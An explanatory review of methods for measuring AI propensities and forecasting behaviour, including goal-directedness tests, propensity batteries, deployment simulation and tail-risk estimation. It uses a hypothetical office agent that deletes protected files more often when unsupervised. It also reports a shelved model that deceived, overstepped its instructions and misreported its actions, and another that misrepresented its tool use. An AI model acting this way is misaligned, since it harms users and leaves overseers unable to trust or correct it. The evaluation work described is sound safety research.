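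In the earlier sample report, the office agent deleted protected files in 12 of 60 errands. Suppose a supervisor was logged in for 30 of the 60 errands. The agent may have deleted files in six errands with a supervisor and six without, or in none with a supervisor and 12 without. The estimated risk of deletion on an unsupervised errand is 20 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second.

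### Varying the situation on purpose

An if-then profile is very close to what Voudouris and colleagues mean by a disposition. To measure one, they first specify the system they are testing. They then name the features of the situation that should affect its behaviour, and decide how to measure those features before running any tests. Finally, they vary the features while keeping the system the same, and estimate

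$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta),$$

the probability of a behaviour $v$, given the features of the situation $\pi$ and the properties of the system $\theta$.

The order of these steps prevents circular reasoning. If an evaluator calls a situation tempting because the agent gave in to it, then the conclusion that the agent gives in to temptation is true by definition.

When an evaluator measures capabilities, the task features that matter are the demands the task places on the system. For arithmetic, for example, Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve or surface that shows where the system starts to fail. An evaluator who needs one number could report the largest number of steps at which success remains likely.

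For propensities, the features are incentives. The office's evaluator might suspect that the agent deletes protected files more often when no supervisor is logged in, and when the user has complained about delays. Neither feature makes archiving harder. The evaluator runs the same errand under all four combinations, with these invented results:

| | No complaint | User has complained about delays |
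|---|---|---|
| Supervisor logged in | 1% | 3% |
| Supervisor logged out | 10% | 40% |

An evaluator who compared only the top left and bottom right cells would see the deletion rate rise from 1 to 40 per cent but would not learn which feature was responsible. Changing one feature at a time from the top left cell would also mislead. A complaint alone adds 2 percentage points and the supervisor's absence alone adds 9, so the evaluator might expect about 12 per cent when both apply, and would find the actual rate of 40 per cent only by testing them together.

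The number of runs needed depends on the differences the evaluator wants to detect. With about 15 runs in each cell, the difference between 10 and 40 per cent would be twice its standard error. Detecting the difference between 1 and 3 per cent by the same standard would take about 390 runs in each cell. The evaluator should also check that the agent can archive the files equally well in all four cells, for example by disabling deletion. Otherwise, one of the features may be affecting the agent's ability.

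Voudouris and colleagues also describe an experiment to measure a propensity for honesty under pressure, but they haven't run it. They would vary how strongly the user justifies a request on moral grounds, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. They would record how often the system gives procedural advice it isn't allowed to give.

This shows how to set up such a test, but the recorded behaviour is a poor measure of honesty. A system that refuses openly and one that falsely claims not to know the answer would both get a perfect score, while one that gives accurate but forbidden advice would score badly. The equivalent mistake with the office agent would be to measure respect for instructions by counting all deletions, including the ones the user asked for.

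The usual way to study harmful tendencies is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into misbehaving. Voudouris and colleagues accept that this can reveal possible failures, but object that testers try only a tiny fraction of possible situations, chosen because they expect trouble there. A successful attack therefore doesn't show whether the system would also misbehave in many ordinary situations. A red team that tested only the situation in the bottom right cell of the table above would report that the agent deletes protected files, but the office would still need the results in the other three cells to know when to supervise it.

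### What item response theory leaves out

Some evaluators try to improve on average scores with item response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each system has an ability $\theta$, each test item has a difficulty $b$, and the probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{e^{\theta - b}}{1 + e^{\theta - b}}.$$

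A system succeeds half the time on an item whose difficulty equals its ability, and 73 per cent of the time on an item one unit easier. Analysts estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which systems passed which items.

Voudouris and colleagues object that a high difficulty then means only that many systems failed the item. Suppose half of a group of agents fail an errand with 5,000 files in nested folders, and half fail another in which deleting protected files is the quickest route. The two errands could get the same difficulty, although one tests whether the agent can keep track of files and the other tests whether it leaves protected files alone. An agent's "ability" would then mix its capability with its propensity. The evaluator also can't use the analysis to write another errand of the same difficulty, because the analysis doesn't connect difficulty to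 features of the errand.

They also argue that one system's disposition can't depend on which other systems took the test, whereas these estimates change as stronger systems join the group and weaker ones leave. This matters less if the Rasch model fits well, because changing the group should then leave the differences between item difficulties roughly the same, so comparisons remain valid. But AI systems may fail for different reasons, and then the order of difficulty can change with the group.

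The criticism applies to uses of item response theory that rely on test results alone. Voudouris and colleagues point out that psychologists often combine such models with a theory of what makes items hard. In some memory tests, for example, people process distracting items while remembering a list. Before anyone takes the test, researchers can use theory to predict that it will be harder if the distractors are the list items in a different order.

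### How much of its ability an agent uses

An agent that fails an errand may lack the necessary ability, or may have it and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing a model on the parts of a task, predicting how well it could do on the whole task, and measuring how far it falls short. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

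$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average return, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return from acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the best return possible with the model's capabilities. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

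The tests take place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block repeatedly, but every reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 0.9 cm, while the average of nine readings is off by about 0.3 cm.

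Everitt and colleagues test how well a model can measure by having it estimate the height of one block in a separate task and recording its errors. They then simulate what it could achieve in the tower task. In each simulation, they add a randomly chosen recorded error to each block's true height, pick the two blocks that seem tallest, and note the true height of the tower they make. The average of these tower heights over 10,000 simulations is $R_{\text{able}}$.

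With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the best pair makes one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17.3 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its normalised regret is only about 0.06, because even random towers average 15 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.5/2.3, or 0.65, because it gains 1.5 cm over random towers when it could gain 2.3 cm.

In another task, the researchers tell the model the heights of the blocks and ask it to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible. They separately test how many arrangements it can think of, how accurately it can evaluate them, and how well it can pick the best. A third task adds building the towers, in an environment that has a 20 per cent chance of replacing an action with a random one and a 20 per cent chance of inserting a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines everything,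 including the noisy measurements.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks. Most didn't make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, although they seemed to fall slightly short in the two tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a worse tower than it could have.

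Goal-directedness scores often did not match task performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their scores were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in the same task but scored very high, because they did about as well as their results on separate tests predicted.

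The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with a few exceptions, when the researchers counted measurements or tested whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell. Goal-directedness therefore seems to be a fairly stable tendency, at least on tasks with blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouragement didn't come close to closing the gap between what the model did and what it could do.

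The method assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together. If it doesn't, a failure of planning looks like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A model may also be balancing the task against something it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short.

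An evaluator could apply the same idea to the office agent. Suppose it finds the user's instruction in 98 per cent of separate tests and archives the files without loss in 95 per cent. If those successes are independent and nothing else can go wrong, it should complete 93 per cent of drive-clearing errands correctly. If it completes only 80 per cent, and random actions would complete none, its goal-directedness is 0.86. Lack of ability at the separate steps doesn't explain the shortfall of 13 percentage points.

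The result depends on which goal the evaluator scores. If the goal is just to clear the drive, an agent that deletes the contracts can have a goal-directedness of 1, so a high score is a good sign only if the goal includes the limits the user cares about. Everitt and colleagues note that excessive goal-directedness is a prerequisite for pursuing a goal by unsafe means, and that many ethical principles require an agent not to use every available means to reach its goal.

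Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, show another way to keep ability out of the measurement. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to find its way to a goal square in a grid. It chose the best move less often as the grids became larger and had more walls, which could look like a weaker commitment to the goal. So they also tested changes that left the difficulty the same, and found that rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, had no statistically significant effect.

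Adding a useless object did change the agent's behaviour. When the researchers placed a key in a grid with no door to unlock, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them. Of its moves that weren't optimal, 75 per cent went towards the key. In another set of grids, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, and reached the goal slightly less often than in identical grids without the key. This attraction to the key can't be inferred from the 98.9 per cent success rate. The researchers could measure it because they changed only the key and kept the navigation problem the same.

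### Rating the demands of a task

Testing every part of every task separately would take a lot of work. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a more general method that uses a set of test questions called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). For each kind of demand, such as a type of reasoning or knowledge, a language model uses a written scale to rate how much each question requires.

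The evaluator then tests an AI system on the rated questions and plots its success rate against the level of each demand. The system's ability on each scale is the level at which success becomes unlikely, and these abilities make up its capability profile. To predict the result of a new task, the evaluator rates the task's demands and gives the ratings to an assessor, a separate statistical model that has learned which combinations of demands lead to failure.

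This answers two of the objections to item response theory. The difficulty comes from the question, so it doesn't depend on which other systems took the test, and the ratings suggest why a system failed. But a capability profile leaves out what the agent tends to do, so it would predict success on Friday's errand even if the agent usually deletes the contracts in such cases.

### Propensities that can be too weak or too strong

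Greater capability rarely makes a system worse at a task, but a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. If a user asks an office agent to delete old drafts and keep the contracts, an agent that is too willing to delete will destroy the contracts, and one that is too unwilling will leave the drafts in place.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build this into a statistical model. Each question has a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and the system is likely to succeed if its propensity $\theta$ lies between them:

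$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)}{\sigma(ar)^2}.$$

The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $r$ is half the width of the band, and $a$ sets how steep its edges are. Dividing by $\sigma(ar)^2$ makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle, however narrow the band is. The researchers make the edges steeper for narrow bands to keep the probability close to one half at each limit.

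Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious system takes the certain $10, and a reckless one takes the 1 per cent chance of $500. On a scale where higher numbers mean more risk aversion, they put the limits at −3 and +1. With their standard settings, the probability of choosing correctly is 1 for a system at −1, 0.90 at 0, 0.54 at +1 and 0.17 at +2.

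If the upper limit is infinite, so that the propensity can never be too strong, the formula becomes a standard curve from item response theory, so the same framework covers both capabilities and propensities. Like ADeLe, it avoids the circularity that Voudouris and colleagues criticise, because a language model sets the limits from the text of the question.

The researchers estimate a system's propensity by finding the value of $\theta$ that best fits its right and wrong answers. They wrote roughly 250 multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being introverted or extraverted, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge (ultracrepidarianism). They kept the questions easy so that errors would reflect the propensity rather than a lack of ability.

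They tested twelve language models, using prompts that told each model to show a propensity at one of seven strengths, from −3 to +3. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the prompted strength and the measured propensity was at least 0.9. Introversion was the main exception, where only four of the twelve models reached 0.9. For Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, the correlation was 0.12.

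The test shows that the measurement usually responds when someone changes the propensity, as any useful measurement must. But the models were instructed to act cautiously or recklessly, so the correlation partly measures how well they follow instructions. It is weaker evidence about tendencies that arise in training without anyone asking for them. Without such prompts, most scores were within one unit of zero. Llama 3.2 was an exception, scoring −2.79 for risk aversion, which means that it strongly favoured risk.

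### What a small gain in prediction shows

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. They trained assessors on ADeLe's 18 capability demands alone, then on those demands plus propensity ratings. They compared the assessors by AUROC, the same ranking measure as the AUC described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

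One test used 360 questions about short passages. Half had no answer in the passage, so a model that always answers would get those wrong. Adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on how the researchers prompted the models. Adding the other three propensities as well improved it little further or not at all.

They repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks that weren't designed with propensities in mind, including law-school and civil-service exams. When the assessors had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, adding the propensity ratings raised AUROC by only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. When the assessors had to predict results on a benchmark they had never seen, the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. On familiar benchmarks, the capability ratings may already give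 enough information about the type of question to predict how the model will do.

A gain of 0.019 means that the assessor correctly ranks about 19 more of every 1,000 pairs of one success and one failure. This modest improvement came from adding ratings of the questions, not the models' own measured propensities. It shows that knowing which questions invite a model to take a risk or answer beyond its knowledge helps the assessor, but not that a model's risk score from one test predicts how much risk it will take in another.

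But AUROC is an average too, and a small gain can come from a few important cases. Suppose an agent fails 310 of 1,000 errands, 300 because they are too hard and ten because it deletes protected files, and a capability-only assessor ranks the ten deletions no better than chance. Ranking them perfectly would raise its AUROC by only 0.5 × 10/310, or about 0.016, even though the office could then foresee every deletion. Slightly better guesses about many ordinary questions could produce the same gain, so the average doesn't show which kind of improvement occurred.

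Exams also give a model little opportunity to act on its propensities. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more, relative to capabilities, for agents that work on long tasks or deal with other people, but they leave this for future work.

The model also gives each system one value for each propensity. If an agent is careful when supervised and careless when alone, that value will fall between the two, as the average did for the children at the summer camp. The evaluator could estimate a separate value for each kind of situation, but would first have to suspect that supervision matters.

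### A battery of 28 propensities

In October 2026, some of the same researchers released a much larger set of tests, described in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. The tests cover 28 propensities in five groups: survival, needs, personality, influence and values. These propensities include impatience for rewards, conscientiousness, a need for power, altruism and conformity. The battery has 8,376 questions set in high-risk fields such as finance and cybersecurity. Each question offers a choice that serves the stated objective, one that shows the propensity being tested, and one that is wrong for some other reason.

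OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions, each with an intended range of propensity levels at which a system should choose correctly. GPT-5.1 then judged the range for each question without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of questions, and for 83.2 per cent the lower ends and the upper ends each differed by at most one level.

The second figure is a weak test. Every intended range either starts at −3 and ends at 0, +1 or +2, or is the mirror image of one of these, and the six ranges are equally common. A rater who could tell only whether the question was about too much or too little of the propensity, and always gave the middle range for that side, would match a third of the ranges exactly and be within one level on all of them. The reported agreement is lower on both counts, so it mostly suggests that GPT-5.1 recognised the direction of the bias.

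The researchers say there is no ground truth for these ranges, since the same written scales guided both the questions and the ratings. They haven't yet used this large battery to estimate any AI system's propensities, and its value depends on whether its scores predict what agents do elsewhere. Unlike the errand with the drafts and the contracts, none of the questions requires a moderate level of a propensity, because none has both a lower and an upper limit inside the scale.

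### A model that OpenAI did not release

Developers already base major decisions on tests like these. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that the model could fail to accurately report what it had done.

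According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human assistance, so lack of ability doesn't seem to have been the problem. Someone who judged the two models only by how many tasks they completed might well have chosen the new one. Greater independence also makes overstepping more dangerous, because a person has fewer chances to notice it.

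Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. An outside regulator would need to know how the company measured the model's propensities, including which situations the tests covered, which incentives they varied, and whether they examined the bare model or the finished product with its safeguards. Otherwise, a developer could lower a model's measured rate of deception by adding easier situations to the test.

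The office could face the same choice with an upgrade to its agent. An upgrade that cut average regret from 0.02 to 0.012 but raised the deletion rate on risky errands from 20 to 50 per cent would still look better judged by average regret alone.

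## Predicting behaviour in settings that were not tested

Suppose the evaluator has measured how often the office agent deletes protected files, with and without a supervisor. If the firm then gives the agent to another department, replaces the shared drive or stops supervising the agent, the measured rates may no longer hold. Some researchers study what an observer could prove about an agent's choices in a new setting. Others forecast behaviour and compare their forecasts with what deployed systems later do.

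### What past behaviour can rule out

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) starts from assumptions that favour the observer. The agent has an internal model of causes and effects, and chooses whatever that model predicts will give the highest expected utility. The observer knows what the agent counts as utility. The agent is also "grounded", which means its model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where it was trained. The observer knows those effects too.

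In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Blood pressure has two levels, also 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart in advance. The table shows which treatments work for each type in the usual conditions, and what two possible internal models predict if a second drug holds everyone's blood pressure at 1.

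| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | What works usually | Model A, pressure fixed at 1 | Model B, pressure fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

In the usual conditions, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Both models fit everything the observer has seen. With blood pressure fixed at 1, model A predicts that treatment 1 will work for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, so an AI with this model would keep choosing treatment 1. Model B predicts 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0, so an AI with that model would switch to treatment 0. The methods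 for recovering a world model from an agent's choices wouldn't show which model the AI has if the evaluator used them only in the usual conditions, where the two models agree.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever internal model the agent has. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. When the agent chooses between only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent.

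Their Theorem 1 covers changes that fix a variable at a known value $z$. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and $c$ is what the agent sees before it chooses. Suppose the agent takes decision $d$ in the usual conditions. Let $f_d$ be the probability that $c$ and $z$ occur together, $\mu_d$ the average utility when they do, and $g_d$ the probability that the variable has some value other than $z$. The observer can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

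$$\frac{\mu_d f_d}{f_d + g_d} \;>\; \frac{\mu_{d^*} f_{d^*} + g_{d^*}}{f_{d^*} + g_{d^*}}.$$

The left side is the worst result $d$ could have in the new setting, and the right side is the best result $d^*$ could have. The observer can rule out $d^*$ only if its best result is worse than the worst result of $d$.

In the medical example, the AI sees nothing about the patient before choosing, so $c$ drops out and both denominators equal 1. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40 per cent of patients, already have a blood pressure of 1, and treatment 1 works for both. Nobody has observed the other 60 per cent at that blood pressure. At worst, treatment 1 fails for all of them and works for only 40 per cent of patients overall. At best, treatment 0 works for all of them and for type 4, or 80 per cent of patients. The lower bound on treatment 1's advantage is therefore 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Treatment 0 works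 for 20 per cent of patients at worst, and treatment 1 works for everyone at best, so the lower bound on treatment 0's advantage is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these bounds were above zero. Both are negative, so either treatment could be the better one according to the AI's model. The data still narrow the range a little, since each bound would be −1 without them.

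If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the condition for ruling out treatment 0 becomes

$$q\,(s_1 - s_0) > 1 - q,$$

where $q$ is the share of patients who already have a blood pressure of 1, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the success rates of the two treatments among them. Here $s_1$ is 1 and $s_0$ is 0.5, so $q$ would have to be above two thirds instead of 0.4. If $q$ is one half or less, the observer can't rule out anything, however large the difference between the treatments.

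The same limit applies to the office. Suppose that no supervisor was logged in for 30 per cent of the observed errands, and the firm now ends supervision. Even if the agent behaved perfectly on that 30 per cent, its record can't rule out any action under the new policy. Supervisors may log in for the difficult errands, in which case nobody has seen the agent use its model of those errands without a supervisor.

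The evaluator can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which errands have a supervisor, so that the supervised and unsupervised errands are alike in every other respect. Bellot and colleagues prove more generally that the bounds tighten if the agent is also grounded in settings where someone has deliberately fixed some variables. Knowing the causal structure can also tighten the bounds, for example knowing that a measured factor such as age accounts for the link between blood pressure and recovery.

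Weaker assumptions loosen the bounds, as these results for the medical example show:

| What the observer assumes | Lower bound on treatment 1's advantage | Lower bound on treatment 0's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure at 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but the AI's model may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but the AI pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
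| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, and 90% of new patients have a level of 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The second row allows an error of 0.1 in total variation distance. In the third, the assumption is that the AI counts at least 90 per cent of real recoveries as successes. In the last row, past behaviour provides no information about which treatment the AI will prefer.

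These are limits on what an observer can prove, but people often make good predictions without proof. Treatment 1 worked for every patient with a blood pressure of 1, so a doctor might reasonably doubt model B, in which it fails for everyone else. That doubt comes from medical knowledge about which mechanisms are plausible, and people have much less knowledge of this kind about the internal models of AI systems.

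### Replaying real conversations before release

Developers can also make the test as similar as possible to actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of users' conversations with the previous model and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next response. Another model checked each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed or unsafe content, and the other nine were things like inventing facts or lying about the use of tools. The share of responses with each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast of how often the new model would show it in actual use. After the release, they ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

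The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, and compared forecasts with actual rates for three releases, across 60 pairs of a category and a deployment. The forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates, and the correlation between the two was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For example, GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses but produced extremist content in fewer than 5. Any forecast that gets this order roughly right will have a high correlation. Using the published rates for GPT-5.4, I calculate a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

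Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Of the 13 cases where both methods applied and the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were about extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so they couldn't show a change in either direction.

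The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The table shows how often the simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than each alternative.

| GPT-5.4 categories | Closer than challenging prompts | Closer than GPT-5.2's rates |
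|---|---|---|
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |
| Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |

On the measure the team chose in advance, the simulation was no better on average than repeating GPT-5.2's rates. It did beat the challenging prompts, but the team corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, so it doesn't treat the result as confirmatory.

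The contrast between the last two rows comes partly from how the groups were defined. Repeating the old rate is off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second, so almost any other forecast would compare well with it in the first group. A developer also can't tell before the release which group a category will belong to. Still, developers most need to know about the large changes, and a forecast that repeats the old rates can never predict them.

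The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The simulation had therefore predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11, when the rate actually rose. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors remained, which suggests they came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

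Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They asked a third model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the simulator had little supporting information, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

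OpenAI now uses such simulations for its releases. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes one with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, so outside auditors could still get a rough idea of which problems to expect.

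The office could do something similar before an upgrade by rerunning last month's errands on copies of the drive. The replay would include risky errands about as often as they came up last month. If the new department has many more of them, the evaluator would have to reweight the results. Errands of a completely new kind would be missing. The method also misses rare events. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

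### Forecasting failures that the test was too small to show

If a set of tests produces no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of tests, which isn't much help for a system that answers billions of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to a failure. For each query, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour, either by asking many times or, sometimes, by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. A query that has never produced the behaviour may still have a $p$ of one in a million.

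They then look at how $p$ grows among the riskiest queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, shows that the upper tails of many distributions have one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for the score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

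$$\log \frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b.$$

They estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of $n$.

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has a $p$ above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ above $10^{-4}$. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold step reduces it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then have a $p$ of about $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7 per cent, although no query in the test came close to that.

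Jones and colleagues studied requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72 per cent of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

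A harmful answer that is unlikely on any single query can also become likely over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63 per cent.

The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries, so it predicts the effect of more queries but not of different kinds of queries. People trying to misuse a model will change their queries when the first ones fail. The test must also be large enough to show the straight part of the tail, and chance can affect a slope fitted to only ten points. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They expect the line to continue further, but checking this would take millions or billions of queries.

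Extrapolation also requires tests in which the agent has some chance of misbehaving. Suppose the office agent deletes protected files whenever the deadline is under five minutes away, and never otherwise. If the test has no such deadlines, the probability of deletion, $p$, is zero for every errand, and the results show no trend to extrapolate.

Estimating very small values of $p$ by asking repeatedly takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) needed 10 to 20 times fewer. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then sampled answers from this version and weighted each one by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe version. For example, a harmful answer with a probability of 0.0001 in the original model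 and 0.1 in the unsafe version gets a weight of 0.001. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will contain this answer, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001. With 500 samples from the original model, the evaluator would probably have seen no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack.

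Angell and colleagues also show that a single answer can be misleading. On the StrongREJECT prompts described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave a harmful response to 1.6 per cent when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each prompt, 74 per cent of the prompts produced at least one harmful response. Ordinary rewording that wasn't meant to trick the model could change a prompt's probability of producing a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, which is another reason to test Friday's errand in several wordings. The extreme-value forecast can't replace such a test, because it predicts the risk of the riskiest errand in a large batch without identifying that errand.

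### The same model in different systems

A firm rarely uses a language model on its own. It adds instructions, memory, tools and an interface, and people use the result within some organisation. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write this as

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $B$ is the behaviour in use, $M$ is the model, $S$ is the software around it and $C$ is the context, including the users and whoever oversees them. A test of $M$ alone can't determine $B$ unless $S$ and $C$ stay fixed or don't matter.

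In their example, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently in a way that matters for safety, but any test of the model alone gives both the same score.

One objection to testing whole systems is that only tests of models can be run cheaply, repeated exactly and compared across companies. If every deployment is unique, tests of whole systems may not support any general comparison. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparisons matter, but reply that the difficulty is a reason to develop better tests rather than to rely on evidence about the wrong thing. They propose testing every model within the same few standard set-ups and reporting which set-up each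 result comes from.

An experiment with three models and four set-ups produced 180 transcripts. Independent raters scored how well the responses helped users check the answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. Instructions designed to encourage such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every set-up.

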